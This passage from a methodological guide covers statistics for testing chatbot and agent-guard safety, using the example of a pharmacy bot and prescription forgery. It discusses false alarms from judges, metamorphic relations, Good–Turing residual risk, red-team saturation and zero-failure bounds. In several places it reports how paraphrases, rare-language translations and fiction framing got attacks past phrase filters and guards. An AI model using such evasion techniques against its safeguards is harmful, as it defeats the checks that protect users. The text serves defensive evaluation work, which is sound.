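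False alarms can change a published result considerably. Suppose the pharmacy's tester sends 2,000 pairs, each with a seed request and a variant, and a judge flags 90 of them, for an apparent violation rate of 4.5%. People then read the 90 pairs and confirm 54, which lowers the rate to 2.7%.

Even 2.7% may be wrong, because reading only the flagged pairs can lower the rate but never raise it. If people also read a random 200 of the 1,910 unflagged pairs and find two failures that the judge missed, there are probably about 19 such failures among all the unflagged pairs, which would bring the estimated rate to 3.7%. The tester should also remove invalid pairs from the total. If 200 of the 2,000 variants had lost the harmful request, the 54 confirmed failures would be 3.0% of the 1,800 valid pairs.

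### Checking a developer's own claims

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, found a much higher rate of false alarms in a test of refusals. Their method, LEST, starts from the system card, a report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety. They identified 56 safety claims in the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, of which an outsider could test 29 by sending prompts. Most of the others concerned the models' internal workings or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat. SORRY-Bench contained at least one relevant request for 17 of the 29 testable claims.

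What counts as evidence against a claim also depends on the claim. One claim was that models occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so a model that refused a request and then complied with a variant would support it. The researchers judged that such a switch would count against 11 of the 29 testable claims, and SORRY-Bench had relevant requests for nine of these.

Seven kinds of change, such as replacing words with synonyms, deleting adjectives and paraphrasing, produced 1,836 variants of 97 harmful requests. Three judge models, deciding by majority vote, flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but complied with a variant. Three researchers then checked every case.

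| Result of the human check | Cases |
|---|---|
| The variant had lost the harmful intent | 159 |
| The model had not really complied | 94 |
| Unclear, or the researchers disagreed | 40 |
| Confirmed failure | 19 |

Across the two models, the researchers had 3,417 responses to variants of requests that the same model had refused. The human check lowered the failure rate from 9.1% to 0.6%.

When the researchers read a random sample of 150 variants, 134 had kept the harmful intent, but only 88 of the 312 flagged variants clearly had. This happens because models readily answer variants that have become harmless. Suppose 10% of variants have lost the harm, and a model answers half of those but only 1% of the rest. Then 85% of the variants it answers will be harmless. Testers therefore need to check the variants that appear to cause failures, because a random sample of all variants can look good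 even when most of the apparent failures are harmless.

The 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine refusal claims that the test covered, although the count depends on how broadly one reads the claims. For example, Moshood and colleagues counted a response that listed ethnic slurs as a counterexample to the claim in Anthropic's card that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The response is clearly a failure, but the claim appears in a passage about one particular bias test, and Anthropic may have meant it to describe only the results of that bias test. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on which claims a switch from refusal to compliance would contradict.

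Other testers start from a list of relations. Moshood and colleagues describe LLMSafetyChoice, a multilingual test set from *Safety Evaluation for Large Language Models with Metamorphic Testing* by Xing, Huang and others (2026). It includes seven metamorphic relations for checking whether a model's safety behaviour stays consistent under controlled changes to the input. With such a list, a tester can look for failures that no developer has mentioned. Tests based on a developer's claims leave out any harm the claims don't cover, but they show which public statement a failure contradicts.

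### Paraphrases and rare languages

A system can pass a fixed test because its defences match the test's wording. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, built simulated chatbot servers with different defences. The full set included a filter for known attack phrases, usage limits, and a login for the system's tools. A program sent 17 fixed test attacks and recorded 40 signs of weakness on an undefended server and none on the fully defended one.

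Maiorano then sent the same servers a separate set of 60 attacks and five paraphrases of each. The fully defended server blocked only 6 of the 60 originals and 5 of the 300 paraphrases. The filter therefore failed mainly because it didn't recognise the new attacks even in their original wording. Paraphrasing made things worse, since the six blocked attacks had 30 paraphrases and at least 25 of those got through, given that the server blocked only five paraphrases in total.

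The test was severe and the defence weak, because the filter matched particular phrases and Maiorano instructed the paraphrasing model to avoid the telltale words of the originals. People checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases to see whether they had kept their intent. The block rates were the same with a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the filter, but the test identified refusals by a set phrase, so it could have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

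Demirkiran and Ernstberger, at the security company Kontext, took more care to separate the effect of a transformation from noise. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), they tested 19 guards, models that check each action an AI agent is about to take and block it if it seems unsafe. For 1,220 agent actions, they translated only the user's instruction. For comparison, they reworded the instruction in English in six ways and, as a placebo, changed only its spacing.

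The placebo mattered because some guards are inconsistent even when the words stay the same. One changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing changed. The researchers therefore subtracted each guard's placebo rate from its rate under translation. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average difference rose from 1.5 percentage points for French to 4.4 for Amharic, the rarest of the five languages in training data. For general-purpose guards, English rewording added at most 1.4 points to the placebo rate.

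Guards trained specifically to check agents changed their verdicts the most. One, ShieldAgent, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the instruction was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% for the placebo. Its accuracy still improved slightly, and it wrongly blocked fewer safe actions than in English, where it blocked 44% of them. Another small guard's detection rate for attacks fell by 7.4 percentage points with translation into Amharic. A tester who counted only changed verdicts would miss that translation helped one guard and harmed the other.

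The changes also clustered in a few instructions. After a request for a hotel in Paris, one guard blocked 12% of actions when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish. The test had only 58 distinct instructions, so a different selection could have given quite different averages. Nobody on the team could read Swahili or Amharic, so they checked those versions with two models and by translating them back into English.

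### Consistent but wrong

The strongest guard in that study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts in all five languages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger then removed the user's instruction, and the guard still gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. Its consistency across languages therefore doesn't show that it understood the translated instructions. It was about 98% accurate on this test because the record of the agent's earlier steps contained everything it needed. But where the same action is safe for one instruction and unsafe for another, a guard that ignored the instruction would make mistakes that no translation test could reveal.

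A chatbot can also satisfy these relations without being safe. One that always helps with forgery gives the same verdict in every language, and so does one that refuses every message. Both also satisfy the relation that evidence of harmful intent should not make a chatbot more likely to help, since their chance of helping never changes. So does a chatbot that ignores the request and helps at random half the time, if the tester compares probabilities.

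Maiorano's results contain a real example of this. The 54 attacks that got past the filter in their original wording had 270 paraphrases, and at least 265 of those also got through. If a test only requires the verdict to stay the same, the defence passed on at least 265 pairs, even though it let through both the original and the paraphrase in each one.

Cho and colleagues had the correct answer to every source input, so they could measure how often consistent answers were wrong. In about 27% of test groups, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the relations flagged only about a quarter of the wrong original answers. In about 11% of groups, the original answer was right but the relation failed, sometimes because the model made a mistake on the follow-up that testing the original alone would have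 missed.

The remedy is to judge some responses directly as well as comparing them. Moshood and colleagues counted only cases where the model refused the original request, so a model that always complied could not pass by being consistent. Testers can use harmless requests to detect a chatbot that always refuses. To detect a guard that ignores the instruction, they could keep the action the same, such as a bank transfer, and change the instruction from making the payment to checking the balance, which should change the guard's verdict.

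### When a set of relations is adequate

Testers can't aim to cover all relations, just as they can't aim to cover all transformations, because they can almost always think of another one. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, point out that nobody can obtain a complete list of the properties a program must have. They instead require that the source inputs satisfy an ordinary coverage criterion and that testers check each input against at least k different relations. In experiments on seven programs, test sets that scored higher on their measure usually detected more faults.

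Their definition of "different" is helpful for safety tests because it counts relations as different only if they require different relationships between the outputs. The pharmacy's tester might translate a request, make it formal and turn it into an email, but these changes would count as one relation (k = 1) because all three should leave the verdict the same. Including a test that adds evidence of harmful intent would raise k to 2, and including one that removes the harm would raise it to 3.

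The share of a published catalogue that a tester has used is a poorer guide. Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of the 191 relations in their catalogue, or 19%, but the catalogue has separate entries for replacing words with synonyms, replacing only nouns, and replacing only words in one part of the input. For sentiment, the task with the most relations, 20 of the 32 came from a single paper. Like Iyer and colleagues' count of attack categories, the percentage partly reflects what researchers happened to write about. The share of a developer's claims that a test covers has a different weakness, because the developer could raise it by publishing fewer claims.

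A program can also search for the most productive relations. In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) looked for groups of relations that exposed the most failures with the least text sent to and received from the model. They allowed several changes to the same input and compared four search methods with random selection on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. The method that found the best groups also used the most computation.

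To avoid rewarding changes that garble the text, they multiplied each failure rate by a score for how similar the new text was to the original. In their example, a mild change with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while a heavy one with a failure rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07. This is sensible, but similar wording doesn't guarantee the same harm. Moshood and colleagues required high similarity scores for most of their variants, and some still lost the harmful intent. A search for high failure rates can also keep several relations that expose the same weakness and discard one that would reveal a rare but serious failure.

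Planting faults is a more direct check. For ordinary software, *Improving The Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Test Suites Using Metamorphic Testing* (2020) added metamorphic tests to test sets for four pieces of code and measured how many more planted faults the sets detected. The pharmacy's tester could similarly make copies of the chatbot that misbehave in known ways and check which relations detect the misbehavior. The table assumes that each copy behaves correctly apart from its planted fault and that all source requests are in English and either harmful or borderline.

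| Planted fault | Translate | Add harmful intent | Remove the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with forgery only in Swahili | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Helps more when the customer admits a plan to deceive | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Helps with every request | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Refuses every request | Missed | Missed | Detected |

No single relation detects all four faults. A tester who used only translations would detect just one, however many languages they covered. If another copy refused every message in Swahili, all three relations would miss the fault. To detect it, the tester would also need translations of harmless requests.

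The result depends on which faults the tester thinks of planting and how strong they are. A copy that always helps in Swahili is easy to catch, but one that helps in only 5% of runs could pass a test with few repeats. A set of relations that detects every obvious planted fault could still miss weaker forms of the same faults.

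## Stopping when new tests find no new kinds of failure

A tester without a complete list of variants or relations can still stop when new tests almost never reveal a new kind of failure. Testers call this point saturation. The idea comes from fuzzing, in which a program generates many inputs, often by making random changes to existing files, then runs the software on each and checks for crashes. A fuzzer can run indefinitely, so someone has to decide when to stop it.

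A discovery curve plots the number of kinds of behaviour found so far against the number of tests. Suppose the pharmacy's first 1,000 tests reveal 26 kinds of failure and the next 9,000 reveal 14 more. The curve has flattened a lot, but its shape alone doesn't show how many kinds are left to find.

The time since the last discovery is a poor guide too. Böhme (2018), in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery*, ran the popular fuzzer AFL on a program that reads image files and counted the different paths that AFL's inputs took through the code. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, the last of them 18 minutes earlier. After 24 hours, it had found only about 150 more, the last of them 31 seconds earlier. Although the last discovery was more recent at 24 hours, Böhme estimated that the chance of the next input revealing a new path had fallen to about a ninth of what it was at 12 hours.

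### Estimating what the tests have missed

Böhme borrowed that estimate from ecology. An ecologist who surveys insects in a rain forest catches some species many times and misses others. In Böhme's analogy, each test is a captured insect, each kind of behaviour is a species, and the forest is everything the fuzzer could generate. If almost every species caught has turned up many times, the ecologist has probably missed few, but if many have turned up only once, the ecologist has probably missed others by chance.

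The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this into a number. Suppose a random test reveals kind i with probability pᵢ. All n tests miss that kind with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected chance that the next test reveals an unseen kind is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

where the sum runs over all kinds. The chance that kind i appears exactly once in n tests is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Let f₁ be the number of kinds seen exactly once. Adding up those chances and dividing by n gives

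E[f₁]/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is the expected chance of a new kind after n − 1 tests, which for large n is nearly the same as the chance after n. The tester can therefore estimate the residual risk as f₁/n. (*Forking* (2026), a paper on language models that overfit to repeated text, uses the same identity.) Setting aside each test in turn gives the same estimate, because the other tests fail to reveal its kind only if that kind was seen once.

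Suppose the pharmacy sends 10,000 requests, drawn at random from a large pool, and gets 300 failures. People sort these into 40 kinds, six of which appear only once. All acceptable responses together count as one more kind. The residual risk is 6/10,000, or 0.0006. If the chatbot then receives ten million similar requests, about 6,000 of them will produce kinds of failure that did not appear in the test. These could all be one kind or a mixture of many.

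The chatbot can be unsafe even if its residual risk is low. It fails on 3% of requests, so if nobody repairs it, ten million requests would produce about 300,000 failures, 98% of them of kinds the pharmacy already knows about.

The estimate is also rough. By chance, three or ten kinds could easily have appeared once instead of six, which would have put the estimate at 0.0003 or 0.001. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any mixture of kinds. With 10,000 tests, the estimate is within about 0.05 of the truth at least 95% of the time, but that margin is more than 80 times the pharmacy's estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n for n tests, or a typical error of about 0.008 for 10,000 tests. Both figures allow for mixtures in which far more than six kinds would appear once, so they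 are probably too pessimistic here.

Because the formula effectively counts one test too few, it errs slightly on the high side. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend it as a cautious figure for deciding whether to release software. But it is an upper bound only on average. When they simulated 25 encounters with 20 equally common bugs, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true average 27.7%, yet in any one simulation the estimate was high enough only 53% of the time. If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, which doesn't prove that nothing is left. (For tests with no failures at all, see "How much a test with no failures proves".)

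### Which requests the estimate describes

The derivation assumes that the tests are independent random draws from one source, that the chatbot doesn't change, and that people sort every response correctly. Even then, the result applies only to further requests from the same source. Böhme notes the same limit for AFL, whose results hold only for inputs it can generate from its starting files.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the tests used for a release decision should come from users. Ten defects behind an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen, and a fuzzer's chance of finding a defect is a poor guide to how many users will encounter it. If the pharmacy draws its tests evenly from its 1,024 variants, a quarter of them are in Swahili, and the 0.0006 estimate applies to customers whose messages have the same mix. A random sample from the chatbot's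 logs would give an estimate for the actual customers. Neither estimate covers someone who is trying to break the chatbot. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies this kind of estimate to attackers, but only to those with similar or fewer resources than the tester and a fuzzer that is no more efficient.

Independence is hard to achieve with human testers. In Ganguli and colleagues' red-team exercise, about 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks. If one of them finds a weakness and uses it twenty times, that kind of failure looks common, even if nobody else would have found it. Fewer kinds then appear exactly once, which makes the estimate too low. Running 100 requests 100 times each causes the same problem, because the 10,000 results are not independent.

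One remedy is to count workers instead of attacks. If 50 workers have taken part and ten kinds of failure were each found by only one worker, another similar worker can be expected to find about 10/50, or 0.2, new kinds.

A red team using this method also has to record every failure it sees, including repeats. Many bug lists contain only one entry per problem, so every kind of failure appears exactly once and the estimate is useless.

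### What counts as one kind of failure

The same 300 failures can give very different estimates, depending on how finely people sort them.

| How the pharmacy sorts its 300 failures | Kinds seen once | Residual risk | Unseen kinds in ten million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as one kind, "helped with forgery" | 0 | 0 | 0 failures |
| Into 40 kinds | 6 | 0.0006 | 6,000 failures |
| More finely, by method and language | 30 | 0.003 | 30,000 failures |
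| Every failure as its own kind | 300 | 0.03 | 300,000 failures |

The estimate in the third row is five times the one in the second, although the chatbot and the tests are the same. Neither figure is wrong, because whether a Hindi version of a familiar failure counts as new depends on whether failures are sorted by language. But a company that wants a low figure can get one by using broad categories, and with a single category it can reach zero after two failures. If every failure gets its own category, the estimate equals the overall failure rate.

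Ordinary crashes are easier to sort than a language model's failures because each crash happens at a particular place in the code. Testers of a language model have to choose another way to sort, such as by the harm done, by the type of transformation that caused the failure, or by the repair that would prevent it. Sorting by repair appeals to developers, who want to know how many problems are left to fix. However, nobody knows in advance how many failures a round of retraining will prevent. It might stop only the failure caused by one wording of a request, or it might stop a hundred unrelated failures. For the pharmacy, harm is probably the better choice, since a forged prescription for a strong painkiller matters more than one for a skin cream, whatever wording produced it. The pharmacy should set the categories before the test and have two people sort a sample separately, because people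 can sort the same failures differently. Iyer and colleagues' experts agreed on the fine category of only 70% of attacks.

Software can sort failures by grouping similar ones into clusters, but the number of clusters tends to rise with the number of failures, even if the failures are no more varied. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found that models with higher error rates had more clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.864, and concluded that the number of clusters is a meaningful sign of variety. That may be true, but the correlation could also arise because the software had more failures to sort from those models. Ecologists face the same problem when they compare a large survey with a small one. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of failures from each model before clustering them.

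Errors by the judge matter more here than they do for a failure rate, because a false alarm often resembles nothing else in the results and so gets counted as a kind seen once. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) checked one automated judge against human labels on two sets of attack prompts, and only 58% to 60% of the responses the judge had labeled as failures were real failures. If the same were true of the pharmacy's six rare kinds, only three or four would be real. Checking those six responses by hand is worth the few minutes it takes. The check can only lower the estimate, though, since it won't find rare failures that the judge may have missed among the responses it passed.

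A single response can also contain several failures. The chatbot might explain how to forge a prescription, invent a doctor's registration number and reveal another customer's address. Counting these as three kinds seen once would exaggerate the chance that the next response contains something new. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an extreme example from ordinary software. The hundredth test enters a new part of a program, and the number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The usual Good–Turing formula then gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, their method's typical error was a fifth of Good–Turing's, and a tester who used it to decide when to stop would have wasted about a seventh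 as much time.

### When the tester learns from earlier results

Most modern fuzzers base new inputs on earlier ones, so the inputs aren't independent. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and modifies it further. Automated red-teaming often works similarly, building on prompts that have already succeeded. The chance of finding a particular weakness then rises during the search, which breaks the assumption that inputs come from a fixed source.

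Böhme's first study still found the estimates reasonably accurate, after more than eight months of computing time on six programs. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the standard estimates were systematically and substantially too low for fuzzers that learn. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached an acceptable level might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low. Lee and Böhme corrected an error in the opposite direction, so testers can't fix the estimate by adding a standard safety margin.

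When testing a chatbot, it is safer to separate the search for failures from the estimate of residual risk. The tester can search with a program that learns from its successes, then draw a fresh random sample of requests from a fixed source and calculate the residual risk from that sample. In this calculation, a kind of failure counts as known only if it appears in the sample. The failures the program found are still useful as a list of things to repair.

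Testers may also want to predict what a longer search would find. One minute into the run on the image program, AFL had covered 61.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's formula predicted 71.5% after ten minutes, close to the actual 70.5%. But at ten minutes it predicted 71.7% for the fifteenth minute, when the actual figure was 83.3%. Someone who had stopped at ten minutes because coverage seemed to have levelled off would have missed the largest discovery of the run. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's learning. From one hour onwards, all the predictions were within a percentage point.

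Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, reduced this problem by taking many short stretches of a fuzzer's record and shuffling the tests within each, which removes the effect of learning within a stretch. They then fitted a straight line to the estimated discovery rates on a logarithmic scale and extended it. For four of the five programs they tried, the error was at most a tenth of the standard method's. Their method still depends on the trend continuing, so it can't predict an entirely new area of failures.

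Another formula estimates the total number of kinds as approximately the number found so far plus f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. With three kinds seen twice, the pharmacy's estimate would be 40 + 36/6 = 46, so about six would be missing. This estimate is better read as a minimum. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, note that such formulas tend to underestimate how much code a fuzzer can reach. They plan to test a proposed rule that the estimates become reliable when the number of elements seen once equals the number seen twice. They published the plan before running the experiments, so it doesn't show whether the rule works.

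### Each new discovery costs more

In ordinary software, each new bug usually takes much more computing time to find than the last. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, analysed more than four years of computing time on almost 300 programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs, but each doubling added only a roughly constant number of new ones. Finding new bugs at a steady rate therefore takes exponentially more machines.

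If the pharmacy's failures followed this pattern, the number of kinds seen once would stay near six, and each doubling of the number of tests would add about four new kinds (6 × ln 2 ≈ 4.2). The next four would take 10,000 more tests, the four after that 20,000, and the four after that 40,000. The discovery curve would keep flattening but never reach a ceiling. Ten million customer requests, or about ten doublings, would reveal about 41 new kinds, slightly more than the whole test had found and far more than the six that the formula for the total suggested.

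It isn't known whether language models follow the same pattern. If they do, a tester can't expect to finish, and has to decide what level of remaining risk no longer justifies more testing. The pharmacy might accept a 0.0006 chance of an unfamiliar spelling mistake in a refusal but not a 0.0006 chance of a usable forgery. The formula treats all kinds of failure alike, so the tester should calculate the figure separately for the serious ones.

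### Species estimates in red-teaming

There seems to be no published red-team evaluation of a language model that uses a species estimate to judge how many kinds of failure it missed. The closest work applies the same statistics to other questions:

- *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly asks models to name theorems and uses the rare answers to estimate how many more they know. Including the estimated unseen theorems changed the ranking of the models.
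- *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) analyses 15 answers from a model to one question about oil producers. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared once, so the Good–Turing estimate of a new meaning on the next try is 3/15, or 20%.
- *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how often a machine-learning system will meet conditions that its data barely covered. It also remarks that researchers have seldom connected these methods with the risks of deploying such systems.

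Some safety researchers have studied how to find failures but have not estimated what remains undiscovered. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for prompts that pass a few tries but fail on later ones, and selects which prompts to run more times. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) generates test cases for an AI agent and measures how many fall outside safety rules derived from an existing benchmark. For one model in an email setting, the share was 31.8% with a simple generator and 56.4% with the paper's own, so the apparent gap in the rules depended heavily on the generator.

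Capture–recapture, another method from ecology, also seems to be absent from published red-teaming, although software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults their inspectors missed. Suppose two red teams test the pharmacy's chatbot separately. One finds 30 kinds of failure and the other finds 20, and 12 of these were found by both. The second team therefore found 12/30, or 40%, of the first team's kinds. If the teams worked independently, it probably found about 40% of all kinds, so the total is about 20/0.4 = 50. Together the teams found 38, so about 12 are still undiscovered.

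The method would add little cost for any organisation that already hires two teams, but it underestimates the total when the teams think alike. If both teams had learned from the same published attacks, they might have found 18 kinds of failure in common instead of 12. The estimated total would then fall to about 33, of which the teams would have found 32. Testing would look almost complete because both teams had searched the same part of the chatbot's behaviour.

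### When only the search has run dry

A single red-teaming program can produce the same illusion if it discovers one trick that works and keeps using it. New kinds of failure stop appearing, the number of kinds seen only once falls, and the estimated residual risk approaches zero, even though the chatbot may still have many other weaknesses.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this sort of narrowing. One model wrote attacks on another, and a judge marked which ones succeeded. Training rewarded the attacker for successful attacks and taught the defender to refuse them. Tava did three runs of 12 rounds each and regularly tested the attacker on 26 harmful requests it had not trained on, with eight attacks per request. To measure variety, Tava converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its content and calculated the average distance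 between attacks on the same request.

By round 12, this distance was 37% to 39% smaller than for the untrained attacker. Meanwhile, the success rate of the attacker's first attempt against the original defender had risen from at most 4% of requests before training to 85%, 58% and 77% in the three runs. Anyone who watched only the success rate would have thought the red team was steadily improving. The attacker's methods also became more concentrated during training. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical case grew from 14% of successes in the early batches to 63% in the late ones.

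The loss of variety was uneven and is not entirely certain. In two of the runs, variety rose at first. Tava stopped the training partly for budget reasons, after seeing results that already showed the decline, so the margins of error may be too narrow. The attacks also grew longer, which affects the measured distance. When attacks of similar length were compared, the measured loss was 28% to 32%. The study used only two open models and single-message attacks, and no person checked the software's labels for the methods. It also had no comparison run with a fixed defender, so it is unclear whether training the two models together caused the loss of variety.

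Tava also measured how spread out the attacks were, not how many kinds of failure they exposed. An attacker could lose a third of its spread and still find every kind of failure, or keep its spread by rewording a single trick. The experiment shows a plausible cause of false saturation, but it did not include a discovery curve that flattened too early.

Tests of ordinary programs provide more direct evidence. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) compared tests written by an AI agent with the same number of random tests. The random tests gained most of their coverage early and then levelled off, while the agent's tests kept adding more. A tester who had only the random tests would have stopped when coverage levelled off, although better tests could still have increased it.

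People can also stop reporting what they find. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) discusses organisations that improve an AI system's rules by collecting cases the rules don't fit. If employees become less willing to speak up, new cases stop arriving and the rules appear complete. The pharmacy could make the same mistake if it relied on customer complaints, since someone who has obtained a forged prescription is unlikely to complain.

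To find out whether the curve is flat because of the chatbot or because of the search, the tester can change the search by using a new team, a different attacking model or new seed requests. If the first search had narrowed, the new one would soon reveal more kinds of failure. The tester can also plant a few known faults in a copy of the chatbot, as with the metamorphic relations, and check whether the original search finds them.

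### Failures per hour

Some developers measure progress by how quickly testers find failures. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta counted how many of each red-team member's prompts triggered a violation per hour. Over several rounds of testing and retraining, the rate for the smallest model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per hour.

This measure is easy to understand and accounts for effort, unlike a simple count of failures. But it measures the rate of all failures, not just new kinds, so four reworded versions of one weakness count four times. It also counts a serious failure the same as a trivial one. Wei, Chen and colleagues' method for automated red-teaming avoids part of this problem by counting only distinct, confirmed weaknesses per unit of time, and separately reporting how serious they are and whether they recur in repeated trials.

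Nor does the fall in Llama 2's rate show why it fell. Retraining may have made the model safer, or the testers may have run out of ideas, become tired or moved on to harder subjects. Even at 0.45 an hour, 1,000 hours of similar work would produce about 450 violations. (How many expert hours would count as evidence against a determined attacker is a matter for "Attackers who adapt and models trained on the tests".)

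*ARES* (2026) reports a steeper fall in the discovery rate with a more recent, automated system. After the system searched a model for weaknesses and repaired it, the rate dropped from 63.5% to 4.3% in a second search. *ARES* presents this as evidence that the repair was comprehensive. The repair clearly removed most of what this kind of search could find, but it may have left weaknesses that neither search was likely to find.

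A developer could separate the two explanations by recruiting new testers and randomly assigning them to the original model or the repaired one, without telling them which one they have. If the testers found 1.8 failures an hour in the original and 0.45 in the repaired model, the repair would explain the lower rate. If they found about 1.8 an hour in both, the earlier team had probably run out of ideas.

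## How much a test with no failures proves

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot refuses every request in a test. With no failures to count, the Good–Turing estimate of residual risk is zero (see "Stopping when new tests find no new kinds of failure"), which is too optimistic. The tester can still work out how high the failure rate could be.

### From zero failures to an upper limit

Let p be the chance that the chatbot fails on a request drawn at random from a fixed source. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a clean result very unlikely, so the tester rules out every value of p that gives a clean result less than a 5% chance. The highest value left satisfies

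(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests with no failures, the upper limit is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

The exact version is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934 and works for any number of failures. For x failures in n tests, the upper limit p̄ is the solution of this equation, as given by Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*:

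Σ C(n, k) p̄ᵏ(1 − p̄)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2, summed from k = 0 to x

Here α is the accepted chance of error, usually 0.05, and is split equally between the two ends of the interval. When x = 0, only the first term remains and (1 − p̄)ⁿ = α/2. A tester who wants only an upper limit can use all of α, which gives the formula above. For 520 tests with no failures, the upper limit is 0.57% with all of α and 0.71% with half, so a report should state which it uses.

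The 95% means that testers who always calculate the limit this way will get one at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. The chance that this particular chatbot's failure rate is below its limit can be different, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, brings those earlier beliefs into the calculation. Suppose a model has either an unacceptable failure rate pᵤ or an acceptable one pₛ, which Kaur usually sets at half of pᵤ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result compares how probable that result is in the two cases:

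Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by Λ₀ gives the odds after testing. For someone who starts at 50%, 520 clean tests lower the probability that the model is unsafe to 7% if the two rates are 1% and 0.5% (Λ₀ = 0.07). If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability falls only to 44% (Λ₀ = 0.77), so the same result is very weak evidence about rare failures.

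Kaur's choice of half makes clean results look like weaker evidence than some other comparisons would. If the alternative to a 0.1% failure rate were a model that never fails, 520 clean tests would lower the probability of the 0.1% rate to 37%.

The table gives the number of clean tests that Kaur calculates for three standards of evidence.

| Unacceptable failure rate | Chance of passing an unsafe model below 5% | Odds fall tenfold | Odds fall a hundredfold |
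|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The first column of test counts comes from the same equation as the rule of three, solved for the number of tests. The last column applies to a regulator who starts undecided and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one.

The 5% is the chance that an unsafe model passes, which is different from the chance that a model that passed is unsafe. If 99 of every 100 models tested were unsafe, about five of those 99 would pass by luck, and most of the models that passed would be unsafe.

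Kaur found that, at a failure rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. A model with that failure rate should fail about five times in 520 tests, so a single failure is also evidence for a rate below 1%. The comparison doesn't mean that a clean result can outweigh a serious failure that someone has seen.

### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur compared these numbers with the sizes of eight widely used test suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough that a model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing. The largest has 2,100, fewer than the 2,995 needed for a model that fails 0.1% of the time. Such a model has a 59% chance of passing AdvBench (520 prompts) with no failures and a 73% chance of doing so on StrongREJECT (313 prompts).

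Comparing two models takes even more tests. If one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, AdvBench has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

The audit uses only the size of each suite, so it does not rank the suites by quality. Kaur assumed the failure rates, and the suites don't all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 safe prompts check for needless refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a perfect score on either would not put an upper bound on how often a model helps with harmful requests. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and does not claim it is new.

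Test prompts may also differ from what users send. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user messages. Those messages came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks. But a test with no failures on one source of prompts doesn't limit the failure rate on another unless the tester can show that the two sources are alike.

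### Why variants of one seed are not independent

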